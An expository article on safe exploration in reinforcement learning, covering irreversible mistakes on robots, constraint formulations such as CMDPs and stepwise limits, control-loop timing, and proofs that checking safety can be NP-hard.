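# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and the cost of computing safety in real time

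## How exploration can cause harm, and where computation enters

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a controller acts, observes the result and adjusts its behavior to increase a numerical reward. A bad attempt in a video game only loses points, but on a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant it can wreck equipment or injure someone. Engineers therefore add checks that test an action before the machine carries it out. These checks take computing time, during which the physical system keeps moving.

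The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, which *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) writes as ⟨S, A, P, r, γ⟩. For a four-legged robot, a state s in S gives the height, tilt and velocity of the body and the angles of the joints. An action a in A is a command to the motors. The transition function P gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that command a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is a score for that step, perhaps higher for walking faster or using less energy, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action based on the state it observes. A trial is one run from a starting state until, for instance, the robot reaches a target or falls over. Learning is a search for the policy with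 the largest expected total of discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The controller starts without the transition function, so it can learn what an untried command does only by trying it. Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A controller that never explored would settle on the first tolerable gait it found and miss any better one. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.05, a robot that receives 100 commands a second gets about five random ones every second. R-max, another standard algorithm, assigns the largest possible reward to every insufficiently tried action, so its plans lead towards whatever is unknown. As Dario Amodei and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), neither method steers the learner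 away from danger.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Methods such as R-max have been proven to explore efficiently, but the proofs assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, identify this assumption as the weak point. Where it holds, the learner can eventually recover from any mistake, so a bad action at worst wastes time, and it is reasonable to send the learner wherever data are scarce. A video game satisfies the assumption because the player can restart. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems do not satisfy it and would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

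Moldovan and Abbeel's main example is a simulated Mars rover. They divided elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area into 20 m squares and simulated a vehicle that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Under ordinary exploration, the rover soon drove into a crater it could not leave, which put most of the map out of reach. They then restricted the planner to policies that let the rover return home with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0.98, the rover gathered more than twice as much information about the terrain as the unrestricted one (an entropy reduction of 7,680 against 3,214), and at 0.70 it gathered about eleven times as much. On this map, at least, the restriction helped the rover learn more because it could keep moving. But when they required return to be certain, the rover could not explore.

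A legged robot is unstable at nearly every moment, and one badly chosen foot placement can make it fall in a fraction of a second. Somebody then has to pick it up and may find a broken motor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk with its feet close together and to balance on two legs. Their system monitors the robot's height, tilt and sideways speed, and when one of these enters a warning range, a backup policy takes over and steadies the robot. They could not run ordinary learning methods on the hardware for comparison, because those methods failed to get through ten trajectories without a fall, which is too little data for a single policy update.

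Humanoids are harder still. Laboratories usually hang them from a gantry, which limits where they can move and drags on them. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the gantry with a robot arm, connected by four elastic ropes to the shoulders of a 3.4 kg humanoid. When the torso pitches too far, the arm lifts the humanoid and the trial restarts. The arm in effect provides the reversibility that the classical algorithms assume. This works only where something can catch the learner, so it doesn't help with a car in traffic.

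The more common way to avoid the problem is to let the mistakes happen in a simulator. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) accept that a controller trained entirely on a faithful simulator, or on a very large set of recordings, does not need safe exploration. However, faithful simulators are scarce. In AIhub's *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026), the roboticist Jiaheng Hu said that building one can take days or months for each task, and that pouring water or folding clothes is hard to simulate at all. Hu also said that random exploration on the real machine can permanently break a robot. Research on safer training often stays in simulation too. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced a quadruped's falls during simulated training and left hardware to future work.

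### Origins of the concern

Roboticists raised the problem well before AI safety became a field. In the early 1990s, Singh, Barto and colleagues warned in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* that exploration could have unsafe or even catastrophic results, and that earlier research had not addressed how to keep performance acceptable during learning. Their remedy was to choose carefully which actions the learner could take. A simulated robot blended two steering rules, both of which led away from or along the walls, and learned only the proportions of the blend. In 100 trials it reached a level of performance that took more than 20,000 trials when the robot learned with raw accelerations as its actions. The raw version also hit the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better, which is an early measurement of the performance lost to caution.

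Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, criticised E3, an algorithm that deliberately drives a system towards states for which it still has a poor model. They wrote that on an autonomous helicopter this would mean flying into conditions that end in a crash, and that in a chemical plant it might well cause an explosion. Their first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot, exploring the aircraft's limits by hand, moved the sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng proposed starting from a teacher's demonstration and then always running the policy that looks best under the current model, with no deliberate exploration. They proved that this reaches performance close to the teacher's. The proof does not cover safety during learning, since the procedure learns from policies that turn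 out badly on the real system. The claim that such policies tend to be gentler rests on observation from practice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the concern into AI safety and considered what happens as systems grow more capable. Designers of a robot helicopter can write an override that gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. Amodei and colleagues argued that such overrides are enough when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but that an agent running a power grid can fail in too many ways to list. They also suspected that agents with better exploration strategies might do more harm than those with crude ones, because consistently following a bad plan can be worse than acting at random.

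The remedies they considered included letting the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, permitting only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and asking a human before each doubtful action. Asking a human has two problems. The agent may need to act too often or too fast for a person to judge, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. An automatic check that is slower than the machine has the same two problems.

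### A safe result and a safe process

A trained policy can be safe even if the training that produced it was not. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe methods that break the constraints during training but produce a final policy that respects them. They contrast these with methods that add a safety layer to the controller, which have learned some tasks with no violations, meaning no steps or trials in which the stated constraint was broken. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but on hardware a violation during training can destroy the robot before it uses what it has learned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes the initial learning period in its definition of safe exploration, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as unacceptable for a robot to learn quickly by crashing repeatedly. Yang, Zheng and Li are stricter still.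 They require every intermediate policy to be safe, and they don't allow the learner to escape a violation by halting the run just before it happens.

This requirement is hardest to meet at the start, when the controller has the least data. Yang, Zheng and Li argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without prior knowledge of the system, because the only way to identify a dangerous action would be to take it. Methods therefore start from something already known, such as a few safe states, a rough model or a cautious backup policy, and expand from there. If only the final policy has to be safe, engineers can finish the safety calculation any time before release, but if the learning has to be safe too, the calculation must produce some answer before each uncertain step.

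### The control loop and its clock

A machine's controller repeatedly measures, computes and acts. Sensors read the joint angles, the tilt of the body or the distance to an obstacle. The computer estimates the state from these readings, works out the policy's action and, in a system built for safe exploration, checks that action. The motors then carry out the command until the next one arrives. The control period is the fixed time between two commands, for example 10 milliseconds at 100 commands a second. In the quadruped of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the policy issued new gait settings 125 times a second, which left 8 milliseconds for each update, and a lower-level controller computed motor torques 250 times a second, which left 4 milliseconds. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that building controls may have minutes.

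The Markov decision process assumes that the world waits for each action. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes two consequences of dropping that assumption. Latency means that each action is based on a state that has already passed. Limited throughput means that the controller produces fewer actions than the machine has control periods, so each action is repeated. If a calculation takes 30 milliseconds on a machine with a 10-millisecond period, every action is based on a state three periods old and, unless several calculations overlap, stays in force for three periods.

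Computation for safe exploration can happen at three points, with very different deadlines. Inside the control period, it must finish within milliseconds every time, so the worst-case computing time, the longest a calculation can take, matters more than the average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit. Before the backup policy returned control to the learner, their method could simulate the robot some steps ahead and check that the learner would stay out of the warning range. In simulated catwalk training, the robot fell 551 times with a look-ahead of zero steps, 548 with five, 335 with ten and 204 with twenty, though part of the gain came from leaving the backup policy in control for almost twice as many steps. On the real robot, they set the look-ahead to zero, citing the computation budget, and instead kept the backup policy in charge for one second. The robot fell fewer than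 five times in 115 minutes of hardware time. They did not test a longer look-ahead on the hardware, so the results do not establish that omitting the check caused any fall.

Between higher-level decisions there is more room. A rover that has to choose its next square can work on the choice for seconds while it drives or stands still. Moldovan and Abbeel measured an average planning time of 1.62 seconds per step for unrestricted exploration and between 4.57 and 10.94 seconds for the safe versions, with a fresh calculation after every step because every step brings new information. They also tried a cheaper safety check, which took 2.55 seconds and used the expected terrain without allowing for uncertainty about it. It performed as badly as no check. The extra seconds evidently bought something, and the rover could afford them: it needs roughly a quarter of an hour to cross one 20-meter square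 at top speed. (The timings come from a Python program on the researchers' own computers, and a processor on a rover would probably need longer.)

Between trials, the machine is at rest or being held, and the computer can refit its model, update the policy or select what to try next. Hu and colleagues train the policy on a separate workstation, asynchronously with data collection, so the humanoid's balance never depends on how fast the learning runs. In either case, a slow calculation delays the next improvement but does not endanger the robot, provided that nobody starts the next trial with a policy that has not been checked.

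Where no safety constraint applies, researchers have worked out what slowness costs, and the currency is reward. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analyze regret, the reward lost in comparison with an ideal controller that acts at every step. They divide it into a part due to learning, a part due to inaction and a part due to delay. Inaction covers the steps on which a default, such as staying still or repeating the last action, fills the gap. In the worst case this part grows in proportion to

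(τ / τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M) / τ_M,

where τ is the total time, τ_I the average time between the controller's actions and τ_M the average length of one step of the environment. If the environment advances every 10 milliseconds and the controller acts every 40, the default fills three steps out of four, and further learning does not recover the loss. Several staggered copies of the calculation, running at once, can remove the inaction. The delay remains, and it costs more the less predictable the environment is.

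In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the controller choose how long to deliberate. In their real-time Pac-Man, a reflex policy that needs about two milliseconds supplies an action for every frame while a slower search runs in the background. A small network selects how many frames the search may take. Across five games, varying the search time in this way did better than any fixed search time. Both groups ran their experiments in games, where a late move loses points and the next game starts afresh.

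The claim to test is that safety constraints change the consequences of slow computation. Without them, a slow controller mainly loses reward because it performs worse or improves later, and the default action used while it computes only has to be tolerable. It can still drive a robot into a wall, but the crash then counts as a low score. With a constraint that must hold at every step, the default action must also be safe. If the safety check isn't finished when the control period ends, the system can send an unchecked action and risk a violation, or switch to a backup policy and give up the exploration it had planned. The effect of the constraint should be strongest within the control period, weaker between higher-level decisions if the machine can safely wait, and weakest between trials, when the machine is standing still.

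## Ways of writing safety as a constraint on exploration

Whether a safety calculation has to finish within a control period depends largely on what the designers mean by "safe". A computer can estimate between trials whether a robot falls in at most one trial in a hundred, but if the robot must never come within two meters of a person, the system has to ensure this before each command reaches the motors. Researchers have expressed both requirements, and several others, as mathematical constraints on the learner's policy.

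### A limit on expected total cost

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, it adds a cost function to the ordinary model. The cost c(s, a) measures harm in the way that reward measures success. It might be 1 on a step when the robot crashes and 0 on every other step. The designers choose a limit d, and the learner has to

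maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the machine's random responses. Without discounting, a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per trial permits about 100 crashes in 10,000 trials, however they are spread. A policy that crashes at random in one trial out of a hundred meets the limit, and so does one that always crashes from one particular starting position, if only one trial in a hundred starts there. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even the optimal policy for a CMDP can satisfy the constraint on average while individual trajectories are unsafe.

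Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 trials and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within the budget, although one trial in ten costs four times the budget. They also measured five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of trials, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine pairings of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. Only one pairing, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, had an acceptable average that hid a bad tail.

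The formula does not specify which policies must satisfy it, and many methods apply it only to the final policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every policy the learner runs and proves that, with high probability, they all meet the limit. A single trial may still exceed d, because the guarantee covers each policy's average. Either way, the constraint applies to the policy as a whole and does not require a check before each action.

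### Putting a price on cost

The most widely used way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which attaches a price to cost. The price, written λ and known as a Lagrange multiplier, turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one in which the learner maximizes r(s, a) − λc(s, a). The right price is unknown at the start, so the method searches for it. The controller runs its current policy for a batch of trials and records the rewards and costs. The computer changes the policy to earn more of the penalized reward. It then compares the average total cost, J_c, with the limit and updates the price,

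λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_c − d)),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take six shortcuts per trial through an area where people work. Each shortcut saves time worth 5 units of reward and incurs 10 units of cost, and the limit is 25 units of cost per trial. When the Lagrange multiplier is zero, the robot takes all six shortcuts, for a cost of 60. With β at 0.01, the multiplier rises to 0.35. A shortcut is still worth 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the robot keeps taking them. After the next batch the multiplier reaches 0.70, a shortcut is worth −2, and the robot learns to stay out. Its cost drops to zero, the multiplier falls to 0.45, and the shortcuts become worth taking again. The correct multiplier is 0.5, which makes a shortcut worth exactly zero, and the best policy then takes two and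 a half shortcuts per trial on average. To do this the robot has to choose among them at random, which illustrates the point made by Kushwaha and colleagues that optimal policies for CMDPs may need to randomize.

None of this adds appreciable computation when the robot acts, because the robot evaluates its policy just as it would without a constraint. The cost estimates and the weight placed on them affect only the policy updates, which can run between trials or on another machine.

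The same arrangement allows violations during learning because the multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, responds only to cost that the robot has already incurred. Kushwaha and colleagues note that, at the start, the learner breaks the constraint if the multiplier is too low and learns too slowly if it is too high. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes later swings between violation and excessive caution, like those in the warehouse, to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy.

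Control engineers have standard remedies for this kind of oscillation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the basic update of the Lagrange multiplier to integral control, which reacts to accumulated error. Adding a term for the present error and another for its rate of change gives the PID Lagrangian method, which damps the oscillation. Zhang and colleagues object that this method needs extra tuning and frequently does no better than the basic update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The controller reduced oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

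Oscillation can also hide violations when they are added up. If a learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0 against a limit of 25, its violations sum to zero, even though it breaks the limit in every other trial. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier proofs for this family of algorithms allowed such cancellation. As they put it, driving very safely in the next trial does not make up for having crashed a vehicle into a wall. They count only the amounts above the limit and prove, for problems with finitely many states and actions, that a modified Lagrangian algorithm makes the average excess per trial shrink towards zero. Their bound on lost reward grows with the number of trials T roughly as T^0.93, which *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024)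 improves to √T. Over 10,000 trials, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 5,200 and 100. Neither result rules out a crash in any particular trial.

### Keeping every policy within an average limit

Other methods try to keep each successive policy within the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts how far the policy may move in one update and estimates beforehand what the move will do to cost. Kushwaha and colleagues credit it with keeping training safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), list it as having no theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after it. The bound that Kushwaha and colleagues reproduce helps to explain the disagreement. It states that the new policy's cost is at most

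d + √(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where κ limits the size of the update and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action as the new policy would. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 0.01 crashes, the bound allows 14 crashes above the limit in a trial that can contain only one. CPO may do far better in practice, but this proof does not establish it.

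Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a stronger safety guarantee, which covers every policy the learner runs, including those it tries only to collect data. The guarantee requires a starting policy with a known safety margin. To keep policies away from the limit, the method adds to the objective the logarithm of the remaining margin, which falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, and keeps each update small enough not to cross the boundary. In their experiments, one of which used a language model, the margins stayed positive throughout. A Lagrangian method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible reward.

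This method calculates safety between policy updates, so a constraint can apply throughout learning without a check inside the control period, though the constraint still limits only an average.

### A limit on the probability of failure

Designers may care about whether a trial fails at all rather than about how much cost it accumulates. They can then require

P(sₜ is unsafe at some step t of the trial) ≤ p_max.

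If a crash ends the trial, a limit on the probability of a crash differs little from a limit on the expected number of crashes. Each trial contains either no crash or one, so the average number equals the probability, and a limit of 0.01 permits about 100 crashes in 10,000 trials. The two limits differ when a trial can contain several unsafe steps. A robot that spends 100 steps in a forbidden area in one trial out of a hundred averages one unsafe step per trial, but its failure probability is 0.01. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability, but often more tightly than necessary.

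The length of time that a probability covers matters a great deal. Suppose that a controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of failing at least once in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

At 100 commands a second, the robot has a 63% chance of failing within 100 seconds. To keep that risk to 1%, the chance of failure per command would have to be about one in a million.

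Failure probability, like expected cost, is a property of the whole policy, and its definition does not require a check before each action. But keeping it within a limit during learning requires a good estimate, which takes many trials. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that if the first policy is safe, their algorithm keeps the violation small throughout training, up to the error and bias of its estimates. For a sampling error of 0.01 and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an estimate is off by more, their formula gives over 200,000 trials before each update, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a single robot. They trained policies for a humanoid and a small drone and transferred them to the machines without further training. They acknowledge that their implementation does not meet every assumption of the proof.

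### A budget that may never be exceeded

An average is no help to a driver who has run out of fuel. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to motivate a budget B that must hold at every moment and in every possible run:

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

The cost is the fuel burned on each road, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a filling station has a negative cost. The constraint must hold "for every step" because of the filling stations. If costs were never negative, a total within the budget at the end would have been within it all along. With refueling, a planned route could meet the budget at its destination even though the car would run out of fuel on the way.

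A policy for this problem must keep track of the cost so far. Two cars at the same junction, one with a full tank and one nearly empty, should take different roads, and a policy based only on location will be too cautious for the first or let the second run out of fuel. McMahan and Zhu therefore add the cost so far to the state and permit an action only if its largest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. This check takes only an addition and a comparison before each action, but it requires the learner to know in advance how much each action can cost. Finding the best policy under such a budget can also be computationally intractable. The check can also lead to a dead end, where the car has too little fuel left for any available action. This doesn't happen if some action that costs nothing, such as parking, is always available.

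Sauté RL, a learning method built on the same idea, also adds the remaining budget to the state. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward once the budget is gone. The penalty discourages the learner from exceeding the budget but does not prevent it, so the learner stays within the budget only once learning has succeeded. On a navigation task with many hazards, none of their four settings brought the worst tenth of trials within the budget, and stronger penalties destroyed the reward. A related method, Simmer, schedules the budget during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that this has made exploration safer in experiments.

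### A condition on every step

A stepwise constraint applies to each state that the system visits:

g(sₜ) ≥ h for every t.

The safety function g might be the distance to the nearest obstacle and h the smallest distance allowed. Kushwaha and colleagues list similar constraints on motor torque, the altitude of a drone, the voltage of a power grid and the pressure in a chemical reactor, where exceeding the limit once can cause an explosion. In much of the research on safe exploration, the learner does not know g beforehand and has to estimate it from measurements while obeying the constraint.

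A system can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. A car that is 10 meters from a wall and travelling at 20 meters a second satisfies a minimum distance of 2 meters. Braking at 8 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. Yang, Zheng and Li therefore confine exploration to a "feasible zone", a set of states and actions from which the system can always continue without breaking the constraint. Because the learner's model is uncertain, every outcome possible under the model has to stay inside the zone. Checking these future outcomes accounts for much of the computation in later methods.

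For a stepwise constraint to hold during learning, the method must certify each exploratory action before the machine carries it out, either by checking it at that moment or by looking it up in a set computed earlier. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also uses a stepwise constraint, but it permits violations during exploration and limits their total size. Steps below the constraint's threshold do not offset steps above it.

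Zhang and colleagues extend the Lagrangian method to stepwise constraints. A single Lagrange multiplier for the whole state space makes a policy too cautious in safe states and too bold in unsafe ones, so they train a neural network to set a multiplier for each state. The method still adds almost no computation when the agent acts, and the agent still learns the multipliers by violating the constraint. They also stabilize training by adding a penalty that responds immediately to violations.

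### Being able to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel, whose simulated Mars rover had to be able to get back to its starting point, defined safety by what the system can still do. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

E_β E_{π_o}[P_{π_r}(the system reaches home from S_T)] ≥ δ.

T is the recall time, when somebody ends the experiment, and S_T is the system's state at that time. The probability inside the brackets is the chance of returning home from that state. The formula averages this probability over the possible values of S_T and over β, the learner's belief about how the world works. For a helicopter at a safety level of 0.98, this means a 98% chance of landing safely when the pilot calls off the flight. Moldovan and Abbeel considered requiring certainty too restrictive for most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly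 always break the system.

They also show why a list of safe states cannot replace this definition. In one example, a safe policy and an unsafe one start with the same action and differ only in what they do afterwards, so the action alone is neither safe nor unsafe. In another, the rover is certain to have a way back, but it could lie through either of two neighboring squares. Each of the two possible maps contains a return route, yet no single plan works on both. The definition therefore requires one return policy that succeeds often enough across all the environments that are possible under the learner's beliefs.

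Return-home safety must hold throughout learning because the recall can come at any time. The definition requires a new plan only when an observation changes the learner's belief, not a check in every control period. The constraint does not cover harm that still allows a return, so a robot that scrapes along walls on its way home counts as safe.

### Average or stepwise

The last column of the table gives the number of algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' selection that learn by interacting with the environment and are theoretically guaranteed to be safe during training.

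| Constraint | What it still permits | Does the definition require a check before each action? | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most d | Crashes at the allowed average rate | No | 1 of 18 |
| Failure probability at most p_max | Failure in that share of trials | No | 4 of 4 |
| Total cost never above the budget | Any harm that fits the budget | Yes, if it binds during learning | 0 of 2 |
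| g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step, with certainty | No state below the threshold | Yes, if it binds during learning | 9 of 10 |
| Return home with probability δ | Failure to return in up to 1 − δ of recalls | No, but new observations call for new plans | Not in the survey |

The counts cover only a selection of methods, and each guarantee depends on its own assumptions. For instance, one of the four methods for failure probability assumes known linear dynamics. Still, the large difference between 1 of 18 and 9 of 10 suggests that researchers who choose a stepwise constraint usually also intend it to hold while the system learns.

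The two surveys seem to disagree about whether constraints on single steps are harder to handle than constraints on totals. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier, both in theory and in practice, while Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder. They appear to have different tasks in mind. A constraint on one step is easier to write into an algorithm because it does not depend on everything that happened before, but meeting it at every step, regardless of noise, is harder than meeting a constraint on an average.

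Noise is the main argument for average constraints. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can guarantee that a drone stays inside its corridor, so a constraint that requires certainty has no solution. Many harms are also tolerable in small amounts. Energy use, gearbox wear and minor passenger discomfort add up, and a limit on their average describes what the operator wants. Kushwaha and colleagues add that average constraints have the best-developed mathematical tools. Wachi and colleagues report that constraints which must hold with certainty usually lead to lower reward.

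The argument for stepwise constraints is that some harms cannot be offset by safe behavior at other times. If a robot tears its own joint apart, moving gently in the next trial does not undo the damage. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that where any cost is catastrophic, a positive limit on expected cost misstates the goal. McMahan and Zhu similarly object that the policy's overall safety would be no comfort to whoever is harmed.

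The critics object only to cost limits above zero. Costs cannot be negative in the standard CMDP, so an expected cost of zero already means that violations have zero probability. But a limit of zero causes trouble for the Lagrangian method, because the Lagrange multiplier can then never fall, and even one early violation raises it permanently. *SB-TRPO* reports that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, existing methods for problems with a zero limit tend to focus almost exclusively on reducing cost and perform the task poorly.

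How much a stricter constraint reduces performance seems to depend on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried to bring the worst tenth of trials within the budget and succeeded on two simulated running tasks without a severe loss of reward. On navigation among dense hazards, reward collapsed before those trials came within the budget. They attribute the difference to the runners often completing trials that were both safe and fast, which the navigating robots rarely did.

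A single machine can need both kinds of constraint, such as a limit on average energy use and a minimum distance from people at every step. Designers can also convert a limit on the total into a limit on each step. Wachi and colleagues prove that, when costs cannot be negative, a trial stays within its total budget exactly when no action costs more than the remaining budget. If a robot has used 20 of 25 units, its next action may cost at most 5. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a working controller on this idea, with a threshold that depends on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the situation. Each action must pass the threshold before the machine carries it out, so a constraint that the computer could have handled between trials now requires calculation in real time.

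## Proofs that checking safety can be computationally hard

A computer can compare an action's cost with the remaining budget almost instantly, but it may need far longer to work out whether a robot can still get home across terrain the robot has never seen. For several safety constraints, researchers have proved that no method can be fast, exact and fully general unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false.

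The proofs rely on NP-hardness. Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the steps grow with the cube of the size, a problem twice as large takes eight times as long. A method whose steps double with each added element is not polynomial, and going from 50 elements to 100 multiplies its work by about 10¹⁵. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to verify, even if it is slow to find, as with a large sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers show how to rewrite a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one.

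### A logic puzzle turned into a map

Moldovan and Abbeel started from a standard NP-hard puzzle called 3SAT. It consists of a list of clauses, such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or E) and …

Each letter is either true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 30 letters there are about a billion choices, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

The proof represents the puzzle as a map. A rover's home is separated from a distant site by one river for each clause. Each river has three bridges, one for each entry in the clause. The rover can always drive onto a bridge, but it can leave at the other end only if that entry is true. A bridge labeled "A" can be crossed only when A is true, and a bridge labeled "not A", perhaps over another river, only when A is false. The rover does not know the values and assigns equal probability to every combination.

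Under the policy "drive to the site and stay there", the outward trip always succeeds, so the rover has to cross every river to get home when the recall comes. It needs a route with one bridge per river, which can work only if it never relies on A being true at one river and false at another. Such a route exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly tell whether this policy has any chance of a safe return could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

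According to the theorem, deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. But on the map used in the proof, a safe policy always exists, because the rover can stay at home. The construction instead shows that checking a given policy is hard, which is closer to what a controller has to do. A route that depends on 20 letters is open with a probability of about one in a million, so the proof concerns the difference between a minute chance of return and none. It does not establish that it is hard to distinguish a return probability of 0.98 from one of 0.97.

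What happens if safety has to be certain? Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, study an agent that is in one of several possible worlds, does not know which, and needs a single strategy that works in all of them. They show that deciding whether a strategy can keep the agent safe in every world is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as anything in NP and probably harder. Their algorithm takes time proportional to

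|Q|² × |A| × 2^|E|,

where |Q| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and |E| the number of worlds. The last factor arises because an observation can rule out some of the worlds, and the algorithm may have to solve the problem again for every set that could remain. Five worlds have 32 such sets and 30 worlds have about a billion. If the number of worlds is fixed, the problem is polynomial, so a robot that is unsure which of three floor surfaces it is standing on has little to fear from this result. A rover that is unsure about each of 30 squares separately faces about a billion worlds to begin with.

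### Simpler definitions that fail

A simpler definition of safety would make the check easier. Moldovan and Abbeel considered three and found a counterexample to each.

A list of safe states fails, as described earlier, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can start with the same action. In that example, safety depends on both which states the system visits and how many times it visits them.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found a related obstacle for shields, which are components that block an agent's unsafe actions. Suppose the designers accept at most a 0.5 probability of disaster. The agent reaches one of two junctions with equal probability, and each junction has a harmless action and a disastrous one. A policy can choose the disastrous action at one junction and stay within the limit, but choosing it at both makes disaster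 certain. When a shield intercepts the disastrous action at one junction, it has no information about what the policy would have done at the other. If it allows the action at both junctions, it breaks the limit, and if it blocks the action, it may interfere with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because an action that can lead to disaster is unacceptable whatever happens elsewhere.

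Another shortcut is to check each possible map separately and approve a trip if every map contains a way back. The earlier example with two neighboring squares passes this test, even though no single plan works on both maps.

Averaging the possible maps into one and planning on that can overstate the chance of returning safely. Suppose that a rover is considering a slope that it can probably drive down but may be unable to climb again. It gives a 0.9 probability to the slope being climbable. If the slope is not climbable, every attempt fails, so the true chance of getting back is 0.9. The averaged model replaces this uncertainty about the slope with an independent 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, so in that model a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home.

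### An average with a penalty

Planning in a single known model is fast, so Moldovan and Abbeel kept the averaged model and corrected it. Each action receives a penalty that depends on how uncertain its result is:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))].

P is the true transition probability, which the rover does not know, and p is its average under the rover's belief β. If the rover knows exactly what an action does, P equals p and the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty is negative. They prove that the chance of return calculated this way is never higher than the true chance.

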